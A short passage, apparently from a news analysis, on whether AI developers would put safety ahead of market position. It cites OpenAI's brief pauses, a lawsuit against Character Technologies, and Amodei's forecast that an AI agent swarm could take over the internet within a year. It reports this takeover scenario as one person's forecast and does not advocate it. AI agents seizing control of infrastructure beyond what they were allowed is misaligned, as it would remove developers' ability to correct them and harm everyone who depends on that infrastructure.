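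The hardest evidence to get would be a developer staying paused while a competitor releases a better model, which would show that it puts safety ahead of its market position. OpenAI's pauses were too short to test this. Time for such tests may also be limited. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet. The forecast is only his judgement, but if he is right, developers have less time to correct their agents than Character Technologies took to restrict teenagers' chats after Garcia sued.
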